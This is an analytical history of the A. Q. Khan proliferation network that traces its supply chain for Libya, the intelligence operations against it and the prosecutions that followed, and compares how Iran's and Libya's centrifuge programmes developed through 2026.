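The network's largest order came from Libya, which eventually asked for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. Each had roughly 100 different parts, so the order required about a million components. The network's members had started by reselling retired machines, but old stock could not fill this order. They decided to make the components outside Pakistan, which meant organising mass production in several countries at once.

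### Know-how from one source, parts from many

The IAEA concluded that the know-how for the Libyan order came from one source, while intermediaries arranged the equipment and subcontracted its manufacture to firms elsewhere. Inspectors name 13 countries or territories where people made or shipped the goods: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Korea, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Being on the list does not mean that a country's government knew about the trade. The list covers only goods for Libya, so the network may have used firms in other places for other customers.

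Suppliers varied widely in how much they knew. Malaysian police thought that some, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, knew their parts could be used in centrifuges. Others made components that looked like ordinary equipment for oil drilling or water treatment. Albright and Hinderstein agree that many suppliers did not know the real purpose, but add that companies often had little motive to check what they were told. The network chose countries with capable workshops and officials who were unlikely to ask questions.

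This arrangement worked for the simpler parts, but Libya never received any of the rotating parts for its large order. A workshop that does not know it is making a centrifuge rotor would have difficulty solving the problems of making one.

Tahir told the police that the network was loose, with no rigid hierarchy and no head or deputy head. He had good reason to say so, because others regarded him as the deputy. Financial evidence from a Swiss trial suggests that he was closer to the centre than he admitted. The judges found that one family of suppliers, the Tinners, had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, including 22.5 million from Tahir. This account of the trial comes from *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, by Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial and put the whole network at more than 50 key people. Both belong to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS),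 which had earlier helped the Swiss prosecutors.

Most people who have described the network from the inside had something to gain. Defendants can reveal deals that left no paper trail, but they tend to play down their own part. Retired intelligence officers know how the services penetrated the network, but they have reputations to protect. Governments hold the best records and release the ones that suit them. The IAEA could check what people told it against equipment, payments and shipping documents. It calls a statement "consistent" when it has enough evidence to confirm it, and "not inconsistent" when it has no credible evidence against it but cannot confirm it. The IAEA found Libya's account of its P-2 order "consistent", but found Libya's account of the whole centrifuge purchase only "not inconsistent".

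Even an honest witness may know only part of what happened. Tahir dated Libya's approach to Khan to 1997, the first year he attended their meetings. But the IAEA found earlier contacts in 1984, a deal for P-1 information between 1989 and 1991, and a renewed approach in 1995.

### SCOPE

Tahir first planned to make the parts for Libya in Turkey, but in 2001 he took the business to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a new subsidiary of a Malaysian oil-services group. Its factory at Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, had about 30 permanent staff. Tahir told the staff that the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai.

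The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, and needed no special permission because the metal was not a controlled item. According to its records, it made 14 types of component and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. Police found no document showing that SCOPE itself had exported anything to Libya.

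From April 2002 a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, worked at the factory full time as a technical consultant. He arranged the machine tools and oversaw production. Staff told the police that he always took back his drawings when they finished a component and that he erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

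The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. Malaysian nuclear officials said they could not confirm from photographs that the parts came from a centrifuge. This makes it believable that the machinists suspected nothing. It is weaker evidence that the managers did not know, because they could have asked why a customer in the oil business needed such secrecy.

The police also had reasons to be lenient. The prime minister's son controlled SCOPE's parent company, and the police had briefed the prime minister in November 2003. Much of their statement defends Malaysia. They argued that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law or treaty obligation and that most of the middlemen came from European countries with stricter rules. Tahir later claimed that senior people at the parent company had known where the parts were going, but the company maintained that he had deceived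 it. The United States sanctioned the parent company's chief executive in 2009 and lifted the sanctions in 2011. The packing lists and production records are better evidence than either side's account of who knew what.

### The Tinners

Urs Tinner's father Friedrich, a mechanical engineer, had dealt with Khan since the 1970s, according to the Swiss court. He made valves for the network, and he found materials at other European companies and sent them on to Dubai. Urs's brother Marco ran the family's finances, and a company he owned supplied some of SCOPE's machines. The family thus took part in every stage of the business, from Khan's first purchases in Europe to a factory in Malaysia that was making parts for Libya.

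By then the Tinners were also working for the CIA. On 18 June 2003 they signed a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. SCOPE sent its last shipment in August, so Urs Tinner, the engineer overseeing production, belonged to a family under contract to the CIA while the factory was still supplying the network. The police took the missing hard disk as a sign that Urs was trying to hide his involvement. He may have been, but the disk would also have interested the CIA.

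The date of Urs's recruitment by the CIA is uncertain. Press reports put it in 2000 or 2001, but Friedrich told the court that he had made the first contact himself, and his answers implied that the work began only in 2003. His version deserves some weight because an earlier date would have helped him by making the family look more like informants and less like smugglers. But the Tinners generally resisted questions about the CIA, and the United States gave the court no legal assistance.

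The three Tinners pleaded guilty to helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme from the late 1990s until June 2003, the month of the contract. They admitted knowing as early as 1998 or 1999 what the work was for. The judges asked why they had not gone to the authorities then and found their answers unconvincing. The judges concluded that the family had cooperated mainly out of fear and for money, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay. Albright and Rietz think the family's recruitment did a great deal to break up the network. The judges said the Tinners had failed to prove this, but they had little evidence to examine because the Swiss government had already destroyed most of it.

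### Why the intelligence services waited

Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan as a buyer since the late 1970s. James Lawler, a CIA officer until 2005, said that the agency took Khan's work supplying Pakistan seriously but "did not imagine" he would start selling to others (NDTV's *Ex CIA Spy Reveals How Nuclear Scientist Had Pak Generals*). Albright and Hinderstein describe repeated hints of such sales in the late 1980s and the 1990s, including the Iraqi papers, which inspectors obtained in 1995. When American officials raised the matter, Pakistan denied it, and the United States was unwilling or unable to produce enough evidence to change Pakistan's position.

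Intelligence on the network improved quickly after that. By April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had linked Khan to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern country, probably Libya. In March 2002 it reported that he controlled the network through associates in Dubai and had his own production facilities in Malaysia. That report came nine months before the first of the four shipments in SCOPE's records.

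George Tenet, the CIA's director, later explained that the services did not act sooner because, if they had seized one shipment or arrested one trader, they would have lost sight of the rest of the network, which could then have regrown. He wanted to remove it "root and branch", according to Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, an article in the CIA's journal that draws on Tenet's memoir and interviews with nine former senior officials. Tenet kept the operation so secret that he often briefed only the president. Lawler describes covert work to sabotage the trade as well as watch it, in ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025). If some of the equipment the network delivered was faulty, waiting was less dangerous than it looks, but outsiders cannot check how much was faulty.

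British intelligence had already connected Khan with a customer it took to be Libya when Libya received two P-2 centrifuges in September 2000 and documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon in late 2001 or early 2002. Tobey's claim that the CIA watched Khan so closely that he could pose little danger is therefore too generous. The services could intercept machine parts later, but they could not make anyone forget a design or be sure of recovering every copy. Libya says that it never worked on the weapon design, and inspectors found no sign that it had, so the decision to wait turned out well partly because Libya was slow.

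In *Case Study: Libya*, the US WMD Commission, which reviewed American intelligence after the Iraq war, judged the intelligence work on Libya largely a success. The commission could test that work unusually well by comparing what agencies had believed with what inspectors later found. The comparison supports the quality of the intelligence, but it does not show whether governments should have used it earlier.

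### The BBC China

In the autumn of 2003 the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, learned that centrifuge parts were on their way from Dubai to Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. If they seized the parts, Khan would know that someone had betrayed him, so the Americans first went to Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. President Bush met him in New York on 24 September and asked him to see the CIA director, George Tenet, the next day. Tenet showed him blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and told him, "A. Q. Khan is betraying your country." Musharraf replied that he would take care of it.

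On 3 or 4 October, with German and Italian consent, the ship docked at the Italian port of Taranto. Officials removed five containers of goods that the cargo documents listed as used machine parts. According to the Malaysian police, the containers held about 25,000 aluminium components of nine types, in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The components included 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of Libya's order if each centrifuge took one.

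The seizure missed some of the parts. Tahir said that parts from a Turkish supplier were on the same ship and reached Libya. He also said that two weeks later he forwarded another Turkish consignment through Dubai without trouble. The Malaysian police found this suspicious and implied that Malaysia's goods had been singled out. Albright and Hinderstein also report that Turkish parts got through, but they blame incomplete intelligence. Their explanation is more likely, because the services had an informant's family inside the Malaysian operation and perhaps nobody comparable in Turkey.

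Libya had approached the British about giving up its illegal weapons programmes in March 2003, before the seizure. The talks had stalled over inspections when a British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence on 7 October. Libya then agreed to let American and British experts in, and it renounced the programmes on 19 December. It claimed that the people who had ordered the parts knew nothing of the talks.

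### Did Khan act alone?

Musharraf still hesitated to arrest a national hero. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, recalled telephoning him in early 2004 to warn that Washington would soon go public. On 4 February Khan confessed on Pakistani television, saying that he alone was responsible and had acted without the government's authority. He received a conditional pardon and was placed under house arrest.

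Many experts doubted Khan's confession at the time, and he later retracted it, saying he had only followed orders. Neither account is strong evidence on its own, because he confessed while in the custody of a government that wanted to avoid blame and retracted the confession while trying to repair his reputation.

The United States had its own reasons to treat Khan as a rogue. Musharraf was an ally against al-Qaeda, and as Tobey points out, an accusation of treason was the one most likely to turn Pakistanis against Khan. A week after the confession, Bush attributed the sales to "Khan and his associates" (quoted in Kerr 2004, *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology*). Both governments would have found this account convenient whether or not it was true.

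Some evidence suggests that Khan had help inside Pakistan. Tahir said Khan told him that UF6 and centrifuges were flown from Pakistan to Libya between 2001 and 2002. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, somebody let the cargo leave the country. Lawler said in November 2025 that Pakistani generals were on Khan's payroll. Several Indian outlets carried the claim, but all of them drew on one interview with the news agency ANI, so they count as a single source. According to an online digest of the interview, Particle.news' *Ex-CIA Officer Says A.Q. Khan Paid Pakistani Generals*, Lawler stressed that the payments did not make the sales official policy.

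In December 2025 the US National Archives released transcripts of Bush's conversations with Vladimir Putin, after the National Security Archive sued for them. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2001) records Putin calling Pakistan "just a junta with nuclear weapons" and complaining that the West did not criticise it. Bush had just raised Iran, so Putin had a motive for changing the subject.

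On 16 September 2005, Bush told Putin that he kept asking Musharraf what Khan and his colleagues had said under house arrest. "Either he's getting nothing or he's not being forthcoming," Bush said, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2005). Putin answered that investigators had found uranium of Pakistani origin in Iranian centrifuges. He also claimed that cooperation with Pakistan still existed, but the transcript records no evidence for it. Used machines from Pakistan would carry traces of Pakistani uranium whether or not the government had approved their sale, so the finding does little to show who gave the orders.

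The transcript shows that, 19 months after the confession, the American president still did not know what Khan had told his interrogators. Pakistan passed on some information and let the IAEA send written questions, but it allowed no outsider to interview Khan. The claim that he acted alone therefore rests largely on what Pakistan chose to share.

Whether Khan had government authority may also depend on the customer. Albright and Rietz believe that he sold to Iran and Libya without authority, and that he went further with North Korea than the government had allowed. Their view fits the evidence better than either of Khan's own accounts, as long as "without authority" can include cases where officers took money or ignored the sales.

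### Few convictions

Albright and Rietz's account names six people whom courts convicted, out of the 50 or more they consider important:

| Person | Country of trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months, already served in custody |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 41 months, already served in custody |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Two years, suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years, of which he served two |
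| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Long prison term, reduced mostly to house arrest |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Long prison term, reduced mostly to house arrest |

This report takes the Tinners' sentences from Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail*; Albright and Rietz report a shorter sentence for Marco. A Swiss court later acquitted a fourth suspect, an engineer who said he had designed his centrifuge control system for civilian use. Malaysia held Tahir for four years under a security law without charging him. Pakistan detained many people but had prosecuted none of them by 2006.

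The time people spent in custody had little to do with their importance in the network. Urs Tinner, an informant, and Tahir, who never stood trial, were locked up longer than almost anyone else. The Swiss judges regarded Friedrich Tinner as the family's ringleader, yet he served only five months. They thought the sentences for all three Tinners were too light, but accepted the plea bargain because a full trial might have collapsed.

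Part of the reason was that evidence had been destroyed, some of it by members of the network. After Libya's announcement, a text message between Wisser and another South African middleman read "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all" (Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*). In November 2007 the Swiss cabinet, the Federal Council, ordered the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the Tinners.

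The council said it decided to destroy the material because it included construction plans for nuclear weapons, which might fall into the wrong hands. *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), found that the justice ministry had known about the plans for 16 months, that there was no specific threat at the time, and that officials could have made the storage more secure. The committee judged the destruction of all the evidence disproportionate.

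American pressure also played a part, but the accounts of it differ. DW (2012) reported that Washington had lobbied Switzerland not to indict the Tinners and to destroy sensitive evidence. The committee found that the Americans had suggested giving the weapon plans to a recognised nuclear power instead of destroying them, and letting Swiss prosecutors keep their access. The council never discussed that offer. The Americans may have cared more about removing the plans from Swiss possession than about destroying them, though destroying the whole file also protected the CIA.

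### The electronic files

The Swiss destroyed about 900,000 files, roughly 500 gigabytes, on more than 80 computer drives. Khan had left the Netherlands in 1975 with whatever he could carry or remember, but a generation later much of his network's knowledge could fit on computer equipment small enough for a suitcase.

The IAEA warned at the end of its 2008 summary that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. Inspectors had found information on centrifuges and, "more disturbing", on the design of nuclear weapons.

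Albright and Hinderstein consider this library of designs and manufacturing manuals the key to the network's success, and they feared that it could become the core of another network. While the network was in business, it had a reason to guard the files because they were what it had to sell. Urs Tinner regularly collected his drawings at SCOPE, which kept them from the factory as well as the police. After 2003, the sellers no longer had a business to protect, and investigators had no way to count the copies.

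Albright and Rietz reported in 2012 that the Tinners were suspected of still having secret centrifuge and weapon designs. Even official copies were hard to track. In December 2008, months after the Swiss government had destroyed the evidence, federal prosecutors reported that copies of some of it had turned up in their own archive. The copies and the police report they belonged to filled 39 folders.

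## What inspectors found in Iran and Libya

Iran and Libya bought much the same centrifuge from the same sellers. By November 2007 Iran had fed UF6 into nearly 3,000 machines at Natanz. Libya had renounced its programme four years earlier, having enriched no uranium. The IAEA investigated both programmes in enough detail to show roughly where they diverged.

### How the IAEA tested what the two governments said

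Inspectors had few documents to work with. The only surviving record of the offer that started Iran's programme was a handwritten page. Iran showed it to inspectors in January 2005 but did not give them a copy until October 2007, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). The IAEA found signs that the page dated from 1987, but could not tell who had written it. Libya could produce few records from the 1980s and early 1990s, which it blamed on repeated reorganisations of its nuclear agencies.

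Interviews filled some of the gaps, because inspectors could compare the buyers' memories with the sellers'. The chronology Libya handed over in December 2003 left out its contacts with the network before the mid-1990s. In early 2007, members of the network mentioned earlier meetings, and Libya then described those meetings too.

Both governments found physical evidence harder to dispute. A centrifuge that has enriched uranium keeps microscopic particles of it, and a laboratory can measure how enriched they are. In Libya inspectors found traces of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Libya said that it had never enriched any and that the traces came from its imported equipment. In May 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some centrifuge components to sample, and the results supported Libya's explanation. But sampling can miss years of mechanical testing, because a centrifuge that has only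 been spun empty carries no uranium.

The IAEA graded many of the two governments' statements as "consistent", or only as "not inconsistent" where it could neither confirm nor contradict them.

| Statement | IAEA's finding |
|---|---|
| Iran received P-1 drawings and some parts in 1987 | Consistent |
| Three Iranian researchers worked alone until 1993 | Not inconsistent |
| The network, not Iran, began the talks of 1993 | Not confirmed |
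| Iran's account of its P-2 work in 2002 and 2003 | Consistent |
| Libya built no working centrifuge between the early 1980s and 1992 | Not inconsistent |
| Libya's 1991 deal brought drawings and parts but no complete machine | Not inconsistent |
| Enriched particles in Libya came from foreign equipment | Consistent |
| Libya received no rotating parts for its L-2 order | Consistent |

The weaker grade mostly applies to the early years, when engineers in both countries were first trying to understand the machine. Those years matter most for judging how hard the centrifuge was to learn, but they are also the years for which outsiders rely most on the governments' own accounts. A finding of "consistent" covers only what a government chose to declare, and in 2007 the IAEA was still trying to establish whether Iran's declarations were complete.

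### Iran's first twelve years

Iran turned to the black market after its efforts to get nuclear technology from legal suppliers had mostly failed. Nuclear contracts with Western companies, worth about $10 billion, lapsed after the 1979 revolution. In the mid-1980s Iran looked for foreign partners to finish its power reactor at Bushehr and tried to buy research reactors from four countries, but all these attempts failed. It got uranium conversion technology from China, which later proved important. Iran told the IAEA that it decided around this time to buy enrichment technology secretly.

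On 28 February 1987 the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) wrote to the prime minister about the purchase, and the prime minister approved it five days later. Iran says the network then delivered drawings, specifications and some components of two dismantled P-1 centrifuges. The package also contained 15 pages on turning UF6 into uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape used in nuclear weapons. Iran says it never asked for these pages, and inspectors saw no sign that it had used them.

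By Iran's account, the AEOI assigned three researchers to the project for the next six years. They studied how the machine behaved, practised assembling it and tried to have its components made in Iran. Iran says they had no help from universities and did not take their technical problems back to the network.

This account would suit a government that wanted its early work to look small and civilian, and the IAEA gave it only the weaker grade. Inspectors had also found uranium particles at a technical university whose role they had not yet explained. But if more people were involved than this account describes, Iran's progress was even less impressive than it looks, because by 1993 Iran still could not make a reliable centrifuge.

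The American project of 1960 offers a rough comparison. Union Carbide's team of no more than 15 people ran a working cascade after 15 months, using at most about 19 person-years of labour. Three Iranians working for six years come to 18. Both groups had a design to start from, but the Americans also had the support of an enrichment company. The figure of three researchers is too uncertain for a firm conclusion, but the comparison suggests that a lack of staff was not Iran's only problem.

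### Libya's parts go to Iran

The network and Iran resumed dealings in 1993. Iran says that the network approached an Iranian company on its own initiative. The IAEA could not confirm this, and Iran and the sellers at first gave conflicting accounts. There is better evidence for the deliveries, which arrived between 1994 and 1996. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods.

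Libya agreed in 1991 to buy P-1 technology, but much of the equipment was still in storage in Dubai when the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya the following year. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they saw some of this equipment in Dubai and received it. Tahir, however, said that the goods he shipped to Iran were used centrifuges from Pakistan. The two accounts could describe different shipments, or the same surplus Pakistani machines if the network had first set them aside for Libya.

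Iran complained about the poor quality of the P-1 components, and the sellers compensated it with a full set of general P-2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Key members of the network confirmed this in interviews. The complaint gives some support to Iran's claim that it was struggling, since a buyer who was only collecting parts might not have noticed how bad they were. By then the AEOI's staff were sending the network technical questions, which the IAEA found consistent with Iran's account of its difficulties.

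Iran says it kept the project small until 1997. Around 1998 it started further theoretical and experimental studies at Amir Kabir University in Tehran. It reported successful tests of P-1 centrifuges at the end of the 1990s, about twelve years after the first drawings arrived. It then decided to expand its research and eventually build an enrichment plant at Natanz.

Iran now bought more from abroad, including maraging steel, high-strength aluminium and vacuum equipment. It named the Iranian workshops that made its centrifuge components, most of which belonged to military industrial organisations. Iran has also said that the AEOI was the only institution that took part in carrying out the enrichment programme. That could be true in a narrow sense if the workshops were only contractors, but the programme clearly depended on them. The workshops also gave Iran somewhere to learn to make parts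 that the network had supplied badly.

The P-2 drawings stayed unused until 2002. AEOI managers said Iran did not yet have the technical and scientific ability to make the machine. The delay is believable because Iran spent most of that period failing to make the simpler P-1 reliably, although a government with plans for a better centrifuge would have wanted at least to try it. The IAEA also looked for signs that Iran had bought P-2 machines or parts in those years, and could not substantiate the one earlier indication.

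In 2002 the AEOI hired a private company to make a modified P-2 centrifuge. The owner told inspectors that he could get all his raw materials and minor items in Iran except bearings, oils and magnets. He bought 150 magnets abroad and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled. A workshop on a military site made composite rotors for him. The contract ended in March 2003, and the owner said he kept working on his own until June. The IAEA could check his account more thoroughly than usual because it had his contract, progress reports and logbooks.

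### Natanz, 2006 and 2007

Iran largely suspended its enrichment work in late 2003 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, and resumed in early 2006. In April 2006 its first cascade of 164 machines enriched uranium. Some of the delay between the successful tests and that cascade was therefore due to diplomacy rather than engineering, although about four years had already passed between the tests and the suspension.

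Expansion was much faster. On 3 November 2007, inspectors confirmed that Iran had installed 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges each, 2,952 in total, at the main Natanz plant and had fed UF6 into all of them. The first cascade had worked only 19 months earlier.

The machines were not yet working well. Iran said it had enriched uranium to as much as 4.8%, while the highest level in the IAEA's samples so far was 4.0%. Iran had fed about 1,240 kilograms of UF6 into the cascades since February, less than inspectors expected for a plant of that design. If the waste held 0.3% uranium-235 and the product 4%, enriching that much UF6 would have taken about 500 SWU. At the lowest output usually given for the P-1, 1 SWU per machine per year, the 2,952 machines would produce almost 3,000 SWU a year. The comparison is not exact because Iran had installed them gradually, but on any reasonable assumption they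 were performing well below their rating.

Iran learned to install centrifuges in large numbers before it learned to run them efficiently. But it no longer needed the Khan network, which had collapsed in 2003 and 2004, and four years later it was expanding its centrifuge program faster than ever.

### Iran's own centrifuges

Iran calls its version of the P-1 the IR-1. In November 2007 it told the IAEA that it was testing a new generation of centrifuge without UF6. Several models followed, including the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6, which Iranian engineers developed from the P-2. Each does more separative work than an IR-1.

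Diplomacy slowed their deployment for a while. Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments one by one, and in February 2021 it stopped observing them altogether. It barred inspectors from the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and in June 2022 it had the IAEA's monitoring equipment removed. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made and will not be able to reconstruct the record.

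Inspectors could still count machines inside the enrichment plants. Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025) reported that in 2024 they watched lorries bring IR-6 centrifuges into Fordow, a plant inside a mountain south of Tehran, without knowing where the machines had come from. Iran had announced the installation in advance, but the factory that made the centrifuges was secret and could have been making others.

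Iran had nearly 7,400 advanced centrifuges installed in May 2024, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024). By February 2025 it had nearly 13,355, according to the institute's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). The increase of about 6,000 in nine months was twice the number of machines Iran had running at Natanz in 2007, and the new machines were better.

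By June 2025 the IAEA had counted 125 full-sized cascades in three plants, with more than 20,000 centrifuges. It estimated that Iran had accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Assuming again that the waste held 0.3% uranium-235, producing that stock from natural uranium would take about 55,000 SWU, over a hundred times the output of the Natanz cascades up to November 2007. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes nearly all the separative work needed to reach weapons grade.

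### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors and has had to judge the damage from commercial satellite images. It reported that the attacks had destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz and extensively damaged the main plant there, with signs of direct hits on the underground halls. It expected very significant damage at Fordow. The attackers also hit sites in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan where Iran made centrifuge parts.

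The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concludes that the attacks destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges. The visible damage makes this plausible, but no inspector has been inside to check. Iranian officials have also said that the damage stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Because saying so could help Iran avoid another attack, their statement adds only a little support.

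The stock of 60% enriched uranium probably survived. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February 2026 that the stock would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the IAEA's yardstick if Iran enriched it further, and that the agency and Western governments believed most of it was intact. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that a significant amount was probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

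Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors arranged to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

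Efforts to bring inspectors back have mostly failed. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Iran did let inspectors into undamaged sites, according to *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, an Associated Press story published by WDEF in February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its work there. In March satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) notes that the centrifuge workshop at Karaj was a target for the second time.

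In June 2026 the IAEA said it could not verify the number of Iran's centrifuges, the size or location of its uranium stock, or whether enrichment had stopped (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr power reactor, most recently in September. Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss wider inspections while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

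Iran can almost certainly enrich far less uranium now than it could in June 2025, because its known plants are in ruins. It could still have centrifuges that inspectors never saw, since nobody outside Iran has been able to track centrifuge production since February 2021. Even a fairly small number would matter, because the 60% uranium needs little more separative work to reach weapons grade. In late 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) identified Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, as a possible site for rebuilding the whole programme, from making components to enriching uranium.

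Iran started in 1987 and took about twelve years to get the P-1 working. It would not need twelve years to do so again. The attacks destroyed machines and workshops, and repeated attacks could keep destroying them, but many of the people who designed and ran several generations of centrifuge are presumably still in Iran.

### Libya before 1995

Libya began working on centrifuges before it met Khan. In the early 1980s a foreign expert started helping Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, but they had not produced an operating machine by the time he left in 1992. The IAEA could only call this account "not inconsistent" with its evidence, because few records survive. Inspectors found a few unfinished maraging steel tubes in Libya, which the government said had arrived in the early 1980s from an unknown source.

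In January 1984, Libya turned down Khan's offer of a centrifuge design that Pakistan had already used to enrich uranium. Libya's technicians spent another eight years with their expert on a design that never worked.

Khan and the Libyans met again between late 1989 and January 1991, and this time they reached a deal for the L-1. Libya received drawings and some components, but no complete centrifuge. It set up a scientific committee in February 1991 to assess the drawings. Libyan officials later told the IAEA that the information had not been worth what they paid for it.

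The 1992 embargo then left Libya's remaining equipment in Dubai, and it never arrived. Libya blamed the embargo, among other things, for the failure of the deal. The embargo reasonably explains the missing equipment, but Libya's scientists had already had the drawings for about a year and seem to have made nothing from them. Iran had not made much at the same point either.

### Assembled machines and empty cascades

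In July 1995 Libya decided to revive the programme. In 1997 it received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and components for 200 more. It reported its first successful test of a single machine by October 2000.

That was a modest success, since someone else had built the machine and Libya says it never put uranium into any of its test centrifuges. If so, its engineers had shown that they could spin a rotor safely, which is a real achievement, but not that they could separate isotopes.

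In late 2000 Libya began to install three cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges. It had parts for many more than these 92. In April 2002, before any of the three cascades was complete, Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons.

Libya had meanwhile ordered a more difficult machine, the L-2, in much larger numbers. Two L-2s arrived in September 2000, and Libya then asked the network for 5,000, later raising the order to 10,000. At the time, it had at best only just got one L-1 to work. Iran had owned the P-2 drawings since 1996 and had decided it was not ready to use them. Libya seems to have assumed that it could skip this preparation if the sellers supplied everything, including pipework, electrical drives and a precision machine workshop, which arrived in late 2001.

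The L-2 components began to reach Libya in large quantities in December 2002. None were rotating parts, so Libya could not have assembled a complete L-2 from them. The network also sent a shipment of equipment for handling UF6, which never arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). Police and intelligence records of the trade help explain why deliveries were incomplete, but Libya was partly responsible because it had placed an order that it could not complete if any one supplier failed.

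### Nothing to put in the centrifuges

Even a complete plant would have lacked UF6. Libya had bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate between 1978 and 1981. This contained 1,587 tonnes of uranium, in principle enough for a large number of weapons, but Libya could not turn any of it into UF6. In the mid-1980s it ordered a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company, but the design did not include a UF6 stage, and Libyan staff assembled only part of the plant and never ran it.

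Libya therefore depended on imports. It discussed buying 20 tonnes of UF6 through the network and received about two tonnes, in September 2000 and February 2001. The IAEA traced the cylinders' route but could not confirm their origin, so it could not corroborate Tahir's claim that the material came from Pakistan. Two tonnes of natural UF6 would yield about six kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, again assuming 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU as roughly enough for one bomb. Even with 10,000 working centrifuges, Libya would have run out of feed before making a quarter of that amount.

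Libya's training was also limited. In the mid-1980s it sent four students abroad to study the chemistry of fluorine, which is needed to make UF6. They attended three months of a course that should have lasted a year.

Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme on 19 December 2003, two months after the authorities had taken its centrifuge parts off the ship BBC China. In January 2004 the United States removed all the L-1 and L-2 centrifuge components. The IAEA found no industrial-scale plant, although Libya confirmed that weapons had been the programme's aim since the mid-1980s. Libya had acquired mostly documentation for the other stages of the nuclear fuel cycle.

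### Why the results differed

| | Iran | Libya |
|---|---|---|
| First design information from the network | 1987 | January 1991 |
| Main P-1 or L-1 deliveries | 1994–1996 | 1997 |
| First successful test of one machine | End of the 1990s | By October 2000 |
| First full cascade to enrich uranium | April 2006 | None |
| Machines installed in working cascades | 2,952 in November 2007 | None |
| Supply of UF6 | About 266 tonnes made at home by November 2007 | About 2 tonnes, imported |

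At the end of 2000 the two programmes looked to be at a similar stage. Each had at least one working centrifuge, which had taken Libya about three years from the arrival of its machines and Iran three to five years from its main deliveries. Iran had a much longer history with the design, but the two countries differed most clearly in what they did next, when they had to go from one machine to hundreds.

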